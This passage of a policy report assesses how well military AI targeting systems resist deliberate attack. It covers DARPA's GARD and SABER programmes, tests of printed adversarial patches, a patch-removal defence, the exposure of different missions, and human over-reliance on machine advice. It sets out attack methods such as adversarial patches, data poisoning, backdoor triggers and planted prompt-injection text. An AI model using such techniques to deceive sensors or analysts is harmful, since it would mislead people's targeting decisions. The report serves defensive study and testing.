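An Air Force experiment in the early 2020s shows why a target recogniser's confidence matters as well as its accuracy. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* quotes Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, describing the test. The experimental recogniser first performed well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, and was right perhaps 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%.

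The test changed the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles together, so it doesn't show how much of the fall came from the angle. Simpson blamed the training data. The military often has many images of one kind, such as overhead views, and very few of other kinds. It is also harder to photograph an opponent's missiles from every side than to photograph pedestrians for a driverless car.

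Simpson considered the false confidence more worrying than the low accuracy. A confidence cut-off of 0.8 would not remove wrong detections that score 0.9. The false confidence would also affect sensor fusion. Suppose a missile is equally likely to be present or absent, and a radar report then makes absence four times as likely as presence. If the camera's 90% confidence were justified, combining the two reports would give a 69% probability of a missile. With the camera's real accuracy of 25%, the probability would be 8%.

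Users could detect this kind of error with a small test. On 40 labelled images, a recogniser that is 90% accurate should get about 36 right, while one that is 25% accurate would get about 10. The images would have to come from the new sensor and angle, because images like those in the training data would not reveal the error.

### GARD's test tools

In 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage research for the Pentagon, began Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme on deliberate attacks. In the call for proposals, also titled *GARD*, DARPA said that existing defences tended to work only against particular attacks. It wanted defences that worked against broad categories of attack, and asked for work on theory, algorithms and ways to evaluate defences.

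DARPA also thought that the usual measures of robustness were too simple to be relevant to security. GARD therefore used scenarios that specify the model's task, the data it receives and what the attacker can change, so that different teams can test their defences under the same conditions.

GARD's researchers produced four public resources (DARPA, 2021). Armory is a virtual testbed that runs a defence against known attacks and lets the user change the scenario. It draws many of its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that predates GARD and covers both evasion and poisoning. APRICOT is a collection of photographs of printed adversarial patches. Google Research supplied practice defences that are known to be broken, so that researchers could learn to find the faults.

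The practice defences addressed the problem described earlier, that defences passed their developers' tests but failed against attackers who adapted to them. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD at the time, compared the programme's openness with that of cryptography, where systems improve because outsiders can try to break them. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, directs researchers to the GARD tools.

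Some of the scenarios were still far from field conditions. GARD's seventh evaluation used scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator, according to *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024). Each scene contained a green rectangle that the attacker could fill with any pattern. Software pasted the pattern into the finished image, so the simulator's lighting did not affect it. For the 2024 paper, researchers rebuilt 20 similar scenes to try the more realistic method of placing the pattern in the simulated scene itself.

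### APRICOT's photographs of printed patches

In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) tested printed patches under much less controlled conditions than most earlier work. They work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They computed 60 patches to make a detector report an object that wasn't there, such as an apple, a suitcase or a person. In the summer of 2019, twenty volunteers used their phones to take 1,011 pictures of the printed patches in public places, from various distances and angles.

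The patches targeted the public detectors Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet. The table shows how often a patch produced a false detection when the attacker had full access to the detector.

| Detector | Intended object, digital | Intended object, printed | Any object, digital | Any object, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

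The patches seem to have lost most of their ability to make detectors report the intended object when they were printed and photographed, but part of the loss shown in the table is due to their smaller size. The digital patches covered 5% to 25% of the image, and the printed ones usually covered about 2%. Among patches that covered less than 10% of the image, the printed ones made Faster R-CNN report the intended object 15% of the time, compared with 7% for the digital ones. For the other two detectors, the success rate was 1% with printed patches and 3% to 5% with digital ones.

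False detections of any kind are weaker evidence of a computed attack. Square patches often produced a "kite" and round ones a "doughnut", so the detectors were partly responding to the patches' shape and bright colour. The collection has no photographs of ordinary coloured cards for comparison. An operator would still have to check such a detection, whatever its cause.

Full access to the target detector didn't always help. Patches computed on SSD produced the intended object in 14% of photographs when tested on Faster R-CNN, but in 6% when tested on SSD. In the other tests on a detector different from the one used to compute the patches, printed patches produced the intended object in 0% to 5% of photographs.

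APRICOT provides little evidence about satellite imagery. A patch that fills 2% of a 12-megapixel photograph covers about 240,000 pixels, while the 1-metre roof patch discussed earlier would cover only about 11 pixels in the sharpest satellite image. The objects and detectors are also civilian. The collection is more useful for testing whether a defence detects printed patches at all.

Braunegg and colleagues trained a detector on synthetic images with adversarial patches pasted into them. It found 98.1% of the patches in APRICOT's test photographs, with an average precision of 94.3%. A detector trained on patches of random noise did almost as well, finding 97.9% with an average precision of 93.6%. Both were probably responding to colourful, highly textured shapes, which an attacker could avoid by using muted colours. Another method, which looks for regions that are unlike ordinary images,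 often mistook foliage for patches, which would be a serious fault in a system searching woods for vehicles.

### Blacking out the patch

A defence can also remove a patch before the image reaches the detector. Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) developed such a method, *Segment and Complete*, with GARD funding. A small network first estimates which pixels belong to a patch. The software then extends this estimate to a full square, blacks out the square and passes the image to an ordinary detector, which needs no retraining.

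To train the network, Liu and colleagues repeatedly computed patches designed to fool it and taught it to find them. The extension step covers errors that remain:

if d(M̂, M) / |M| ≤ γ, the completed mask covers all of M

M is the area of the real patch, M̂ is the network's estimate of it and d is the number of pixels on which they differ. |M| is the number of pixels in the patch, and γ is the largest error allowed, as a fraction of |M|. The software considers every possible square of certain sizes and blacks out all those close enough to the estimate. This is guaranteed to cover the real patch if the patch is a square of one of those sizes and the network's error is within the limit. For example, if the patch has 10,000 pixels and γ is 0.2, the network can be wrong about up to 2,000 pixels. The guarantee doesn't apply if the attacker makes the network miss the patch completely.

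Liu and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 images from xView, the public collection of overhead images that RAND also used. The table shows the detector's mAP with a 100-by-100-pixel patch. For the last column, the attacker designed the patch to defeat both the defence and the detector.

| Defence | No patch | Attacker ignores the defence | Attacker adapts to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
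| Adversarial training | 22.2% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| JPEG compression | 23.3% | 15.9% | 8.3% |
| Smoothing the image | 21.8% | 12.4% | 6.5% |
| Blacking out the patch | 27.2% | 23.2% | 22.1% |

JPEG compression stopped helping once the attacker allowed for it. Blacking out the patch preserved most of the detector's performance against both attackers and did not reduce it on clean images. Against the adaptive attacker, mAP rose from 11.1% with the basic network to 15.4% after training it against its own attacks, and to 22.1% with the extension step.

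The result doesn't show how well the method would protect a search for hidden vehicles. Liu and colleagues put the patches at random places in the image, where a patch can disturb the detection of objects elsewhere. A crew would put the patch on the launcher itself, and blacking out the patch might hide the launcher just as effectively. Liu and colleagues also suggest using the black square as an alert, which could still work if an analyst looks at every image in which the software blacks out a patch.

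The patches were also very large. In a satellite image with 0.3-metre pixels, a patch of 100 by 100 pixels would be 30 metres wide on the ground, and the smallest patch in the xView tests, 50 by 50 pixels, would be 15 metres wide. The detector performed poorly even without an attack, with an mAP of 27.2%. The adaptive attack was the strongest that Liu and colleagues could find, but others might find a stronger one.

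In a test on 138 of APRICOT's photographs of printed patches, the defence cut the attack's success rate from 7.97% to 2.17%, or from 11 photographs to three. Such small numbers are weak evidence for a precise rate. The researchers had trained the network on APRICOT's other photographs, so it had already learned from patches made in the same way.

Newer defences have worked less well on unfamiliar images. *PAD* (2024) also removes patches, and on APRICOT the success rate of attacks against it was within 0.1 percentage points of the rate against Liu and colleagues' method. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested PAD and another defence, NAPGuard, on new patches. Both worked well on INRIA, a collection of pedestrian photographs that their developers had used to train them. On higher-resolution driving images, PAD often missed most or all of the patch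 and sometimes mistook buildings for patches. NAPGuard's average precision at finding patches fell by half, and by 80% under stricter overlap rules.

### What the Pentagon received from GARD

DARPA had given some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office by 2024, according to Matt Turek, a deputy director of the DARPA office that ran the programme. Speaking at a public event, he said GARD had built state-of-the-art defences against physical attacks and noise patterns. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025 because the work was ending.

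Through the transfer, the AI office received tools that it could adapt to military models, but this is not evidence that any programme has used them or that a model has passed a test. The published results cover particular models, datasets and attacks, so they fall short of the guarantee in GARD's name.

Two Six Technologies' *Armory-library*, the successor to GARD's Armory testbed, received money from DARPA and from an Army contract for JATIC, a Pentagon project on tools for testing AI. Developers can install it as a software package and measure how well a model performs under attack. The example supplied with it attacks a model that classifies photographs of food, so a military user would have to provide the model, the images and a realistic account of what an opponent could do.

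### Why DARPA started SABER

In March 2025 DARPA announced Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a programme to test complete military systems in the field. Researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories where they controlled the data and had access to the model, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). The programme's website, DARPA's *SABER*, concludes that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

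DARPA had an interest in making this claim because it was seeking proposals to fill the gap. But the claim is consistent with the public evidence, since RAND's Jeep trial did not test a fielded system and nobody has published reliable figures on how Russian tyres and paint affected opposing software.

Pentagon testing is less developed for AI security than for ordinary cyber security, according to *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* by Bastian (2025), the Army lieutenant colonel who manages the programme. Cyber testing has six phases, from understanding the requirements to having a team attack the system as an opponent would. For AI, Bastian reports, testers had only considered requirements and possible attacks and found isolated weaknesses. The department also had no test range for AI red teams and no proper guidelines for certifying them.

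Bastian thinks that researchers have concentrated too much on the model. His plan lists eight ways to attack a system:

- changing the surroundings so that the system collects misleading training data
- manipulating a sensor directly
- corrupting data on the way from the sensor to storage
- entering a database and altering what it contains
- poisoning the model itself
- degrading the live data that the model receives
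- probing the model to extract information about it or its training data
- using a backdoor trigger or an adversarial patch in the field

SABER's red team can combine these methods. For example, it might break into a camera's computer to corrupt the images, or put a patch beside the road. An attack must affect the AI, so jamming that only cuts a vehicle's radio link would not count. Including computer intrusions makes the tests more realistic, given the National Academies' emphasis on cyber defence.

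### SABER's vehicles and exercises

The programme has two series of exercises, each with a different kind of vehicle.

| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Visible-light and thermal cameras, GPS, lidar, radar, a measure of vegetation | Visible-light camera, possibly a thermal camera |
| Light | Daylight and the vehicle's own lights | Existing light only |
| Movement | Along fairly predictable paths | In any direction |
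| System's goal | Drive to a destination as fast as possible | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Red team's goal | Reduce the average speed | Make the mission fail |

The sensor lists show what the programme planned in early 2025. The red team has to consider effects on several sensors instead of choosing the weakest one, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). This could provide evidence on how much a second or third sensor protects a real vehicle, which laboratory studies leave open.

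DARPA also plans to run the exercises at four levels of attacker knowledge, from white-box (full knowledge) through grey-box and black-box to "hidden-box", which presumably gives the red team the least access. SABER could show whether keeping a system's details secret protects a moving vehicle with several sensors any better than it protected the simple image classifier in RAND's experiment.

The programme lasts about two years, according to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. It begins with four months of planning, followed by nine months of exercises with ground vehicles and nine with drones, which leaves about two months to write up the lessons. Each nine-month series has experiments at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9, and each experiment lasts at least seven days. Proposals were due in May 2025, so a full 24-month programme would run until at least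 mid-2027.

### How SABER scores its red team

DARPA measures the red team's effectiveness, R, with one formula:

R = 1 / (θₚ · P + θₜ · T + θ꜀ · C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, so a lower value means a more damaging attack. T is the time needed to produce the attack and C is its cost, both converted to a common scale. The θ values are the weights given to each part, and they add up to one. The red team's first experiment provides a baseline, and the plan is for R to rise 10% above it in the next experiment, then 20% and finally 40%.

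In an invented example, a ground vehicle averages 20 km/h normally and 12 km/h under attack, so P is 0.6. If T is 0.5, C is 0.4, and P, T and C have equal weight, R is 2.0. If the red team then learns to prepare the same attack faster and T falls to 0.2, R rises by 25% to 2.5, although the vehicle is no slower.

In war, an opponent is more likely to use an attack that is cheap and quick to prepare, so time and cost matter. But readers can't tell from a single score whether the red team found a more damaging attack or just a faster way to make an old one. They would need P, T and C separately to judge the risk to a mission.

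The slides define the drone measure inconsistently. They first define P as the drone's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, but elsewhere they put the mission failure rate in the numerator, which would make R fall when more attacks succeed. They also describe 1/R as a stand-in for operational risk, although 1/R falls as the red team becomes more effective. DARPA may have corrected these problems later, but anyone comparing scores needs to know which definitions the testers used.

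### What SABER leaves out

SABER assesses vulnerabilities but does not develop defences. Its red team will share what it learns with the system's developers, but a fix would need a separate test against attackers who know about the fix.

The vehicles also differ from most of the systems in this reference. A ground vehicle avoiding rocks uses its sensors differently from a model that searches satellite images for launchers. The drone's reconnaissance missions are a closer match, but a drone could complete its route and still miss the target, so the result will depend on how the testers define success.

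SABER also excludes language models. DARPA limits the programme to models that classify or detect, such as those that recognise objects, and tells participants to expect small models. The exercises therefore won't test the tools in Maven Smart System that summarise documents.

Much of what SABER finds may stay secret. Participants in the exercises need at least a Secret clearance, and DARPA must approve any publication. GARD could be open because it used public models and everyday photographs. A list of attacks that stop a particular military vehicle would help an opponent much more than GARD's results would. DARPA could publish average results without naming the vehicle or explaining the attacks, which would at least let outsiders compare field results with laboratory ones.

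## Which missions are most exposed

Nobody seems to have published how often attacks succeed against fielded military systems, so a comparison of missions has to be based on what makes an attack easier or harder. Zhang and colleagues at RAND recommend assessing the threat to an AI system in four steps. The defender determines whether an opponent wants to interfere with the mission, what the opponent could plausibly do to change the model's output, what resources that would take, and how the defender could respond and with what resources.

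Six tests make these steps specific enough to compare missions:

- How far does the opponent control what the sensor or model receives?
- Can the opponent rehearse against a similar model?
- How many looks does the sensor get, and are they independent?
- Can other sensors check the result?
- How much time does a person have to review it?
- What does an error cost?

An opponent's control and rehearsal determine how easily it can cause an error. They correspond roughly to what NIST (2025) calls an attacker's capabilities and knowledge. Further looks, other sensors and human review determine whether anyone catches the error. The harm it does depends on the kind of error as well as the mission. The National Academies point out that a system for fixing targets may need high precision even if it misses some, while a surveillance mission may need high recall.

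### Seven missions compared

The ratings in the table are this report's judgements, not measurements. "High" always means more exposure, so a mission with few looks or no second sensor is rated high in those columns. The overall rating isn't an average, because one good check can make up for several weaknesses. The last column rates the strength of the evidence.

| Mission | Control of input | Rehearsal | Few looks | No other sensor | Little review | Cost of error | Overall | Evidence |
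|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-area search for mobile vehicles | High | Medium | High | Medium | High | High | High | Moderate |
| Monitoring of fixed sites | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Low | Moderate |
| Terminal guidance of drones and missiles | High | Medium | Medium | High | High | High | High | Weak |
| Checkpoint identification | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | High | Medium | Moderate |
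| Remote face search | High | High | High | Medium | Low | High | High | Moderate |
| Voice interception | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Open-source text | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | Weak |

In a wide-area search, the opponent can cover its vehicles, repaint them or surround them with decoys. It can test these measures with public detectors and its own drones, but rarely with the actual model or satellite. A satellite may pass only once before a launcher moves. If the software misses the launcher, no alert prompts an analyst or a second sensor to look, even when analysts have plenty of time. Maven's much lower success rates in unfamiliar terrain are moderate evidence for rating exposure to decoys, ordinary concealment and new conditions as high. They don't support a high rating for printed patterns, which would cover too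 few pixels in a satellite image.

Fixed sites are less exposed because the opponent can't change their location or history. Analysts can compare each image with earlier ones, ask for a radar image and wait for the next pass. The opponent can rehearse by photographing its own site, as Du and colleagues photographed a street before designing patches for it. But outside observers using satellite images noticed the tyres on Russian bombers and the dark paint on Black Sea ships. These cases are moderate evidence that people will notice a change, though they may not understand its purpose. None of the trials described earlier attacked change-detection software.

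A drone or missile on its final approach often depends on one camera and has only seconds to find its target. Its many frames show nearly the same view, so they provide only a few independent looks. Even if a person approved the target beforehand, they may be unable to correct the weapon afterwards. The opponent might also learn about the software from a crashed drone. The evidence on how well attacks work is weak, because photographs show that Russian crews used tyres and stripes but not how often weapons missed as a result.

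At a checkpoint, soldiers can ask a person to uncover his face, take another picture and check his fingerprints or irises. But he can practise a disguise on commercial software, and the soldiers may be tired and have a long queue. A false match can lead to detention. NIST's tests are strong evidence of how accurate face recognition is with good pictures, but no army seems to have published error rates from its checkpoints.

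Remote face search lacks most of these checks. The person can turn away from a distant camera or cover his face, and investigators may have only one picture. They often have hours to review the candidates, which helps them reject false matches but not find a person the search missed. The public tests measure the effects of distance and poor image quality fairly well, but they provide much less information about people who are trying to avoid recognition.

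Speakers who expect to be intercepted can disguise their voices or send cloned ones, because they control everything they transmit. An agency can check a voice match by comparing several calls, locating the transmitter and having an analyst listen. The cost rating is medium on the assumption that the agency looks for other evidence before acting on a match. The evidence for the voice ratings comes almost entirely from laboratories, and RAND's main test used an attack designed for a different task.

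Open-source text is the easiest input to manipulate. Anyone can publish it at little cost and test it beforehand on commercial language models like those that agencies use. Planted copies of a claim are not independent evidence for it. Analysts can check a claim against satellite images, but they may not. Pfaff warns that analysts may give AI-generated assessments too much weight because the text sounds authoritative. In January, researchers at Wharton found that people using language models spend less and less time checking the results, and rely on the model even when they know it is wrong (Defense One, 2026). The evidence on attacks is weak, since agencies have not published success rates for planted articles or prompt injections.

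### RAND's conclusion and DARPA's

Zhang and colleagues concluded in December 2022 that attacks computed to hide objects pose less risk to US military systems than academic research implies. Their main reasons were that such attacks require too much knowledge and are often impossible to deliver, and that an opponent usually has cheaper methods that work better. They based this partly on their drone, radar and voice tests.

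DARPA, by contrast, considers the operational risks to battlefield AI largely unknown. The two positions can both be true because they answer different questions. RAND asked whether computed attacks are as dangerous as researchers claim and whether an opponent would choose them over other ways of hiding. DARPA asked whether anyone has measured the danger to complete systems in the field.

They also agree about much of the evidence. DARPA itself calls the attacks "theoretical" and notes that nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings. Zhang and colleagues warned that their success rates apply only to the models they tested and that new attacks could change their findings.

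RAND's conclusion covers only part of the table: it applies most directly to wide-area search and, with less certainty, to voice interception. The study did not test face recognition or text systems, and it left out decoys and intrusions into computer networks. It compared computed attacks with other methods, so it does not show that the systems are safe. If a net hides a launcher as well as a computed pattern would, the opponent has little reason to compute a pattern, but the defender still misses the launcher.

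Two of RAND's supporting arguments have weakened since 2022. Jia and colleagues fooled commercial models without access to their weights, and other researchers designed patterns that work on visible-light and infrared cameras together. But the attacks on commercial models were digital, and none of this work involved a fielded military sensor. RAND's conclusion still looks sound for printed patches against satellites, but is less certain for a low-flying drone with both types of camera.

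Other reviews don't settle the dispute. The National Academies found that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against Air Force systems with normal protections. In the same chapter, they warned that such attacks may still succeed through transfer from a more accessible model. They also found that benchmark datasets are inadequate for simulating operational attacks, which supports DARPA's position. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* says that academic attacks may fail in real situations, but it cites the RAND study for this, so it adds little independent evidence.

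### Experiments with wrong machine advice

Armed forces often present human review as the safeguard against these errors, but automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, can weaken it. A reviewer may act on a false alert (an error of commission) or fail to act because no alert appeared (an error of omission).

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested errors of commission in a simulated drone mission. In the first experiment, 135 participants each completed 12 trials. In each trial, they watched a series of eight images, each shown for 0.65 seconds with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change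 the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification in 58.3% of cases. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. If their first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot disagreed, they gave up about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones, so their memory still had some influence.

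The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes and that the final decision was theirs, so a warning and formal authority were not enough. But participants couldn't see the symbol again, and nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right. Holbrook and colleagues note that the task did not model real targeting procedures. It was closer to deciding from memory than to the work of an analyst who can enlarge an image and compare it with older ones.

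In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave people more chance to check the advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. In most trials they then received advice, randomly right or wrong, labelled as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the five easier trials, they could check the advice by comparing the aircraft with a guide. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

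| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in practice trials | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, all counted trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Same error, only trials with wrong AI advice, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The 8.3% is a better guide to the danger than the 3.9%, because an attack matters only when the advice is wrong. The 44.4% is not good evidence that cadets distrusted the software, because it seems to include trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. It comes from 516 trials, almost exactly the number of easier trials in which cadets would have received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 44%, or about 519). If it does include those matching trials, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

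Military education may have reduced the cadets' errors, but the experiment can't establish this. The public did barely better than guessing in the practice trials, so they had less reason to trust their own answers. The adjusted figures take practice scores into account, but five trials are a crude measure of skill. The cadets also took part three years later, after much more public exposure to AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved the cause. Horowitz and Kahn's earlier study of the public (2023) suggests that knowing more about AI doesn't always help, and that people who know a little about it may be overconfident in it.

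Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of trials) as when it described the adviser as still in testing (4.6%). Relying more on a well-tested system is sensible in ordinary use, but it could help an attacker who makes such a system fail on one chosen image. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review that found people make more errors of this kind when software is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Long periods without mistakes may therefore leave reviewers less prepared for an attack.

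Neither experiment measured errors of omission, so the results are relevant to decoys, false face matches and misleading summaries, but not to a launcher that the software never flagged. The participants also weren't practicing analysts facing a real opponent. The National Academies found in 2023 that the effect of attacks on people working with AI is not well understood, and that still seems right.

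### Review at high speed

On the first day of the Iran war, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help, an average of one every 86 seconds. Reviewers may have had much longer for each target, because teams work in parallel and planners had probably prepared some targets in advance. Hypothetically, ten reviewers working 12 hours each would have about seven minutes per target. If they rejected four of every five objects the software proposed, they would have to examine 5,000 to approve 1,000, and would have less than a minute and a half for each.

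Militaries can speed up targeting without cutting review. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, Maven's first leader, as saying that staff once spent about 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it. If software did all the assembly, the same staff could handle about 33 times as many targets and still spend as long analysing each one.

Some estimates of the gain are larger. An anonymous NGA official said that language models made targeting five times as fast, in addition to a tenfold gain from computer vision. If those gains multiply to fiftyfold, part of the increase must come from people spending less time on analysis or software doing some of it, but the figures are too rough to prove this. CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour, but gives no review times or error rates to check this claim against.

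More time for the final decision may not help if the software has already removed the alternatives. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes a commander who sees several plausible targets and trusts the software's choice too much from one who receives only a single "best" target and so can't consider the others. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but a launcher that a detector misses is likewise never shown to the commander.

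The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 killed about 120 children. The case is relevant to over-reliance on software, although it is not known to have involved an error by a vision model. The Pentagon's investigation is unpublished, but officials described its findings to reporters. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not feed the main target database, which still listed the site as military. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that Central Command staff apparently expected Maven to identify outdated intelligence. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

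Checks that don't depend on the final reviewer are more likely to keep working at high speed. Software can request a radar image of every proposed target or compare each one with the site's history, if the sensors and records are available. But to find missed targets, someone has to look at images the software did not flag. If one unflagged image in 1,000 contains a missed launcher, an analyst must examine about 3,000 random images to have a 95% chance of finding one. If an attack raises the rate to one in 100, about 300 images are enough. Both figures assume the analyst recognises the launcher.

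After a military finds an attack, repairing the system can still take weeks. Zhang and colleagues draw a lesson from the radar and radio contest of the Second World War, in which the advantage went to the side that was faster to notice a defeated system, withdraw it and replace it. For AI, they estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks, distributing a software update takes hours and training people takes weeks. The time needed to notice an attack varies widely and depends on luck, spot checks or statistical alerts. At Maven's average of about 340 targets a day in the Iran war, a two-week repair would span about 4,800 targets, although the faulty model might have contributed to only some of them.
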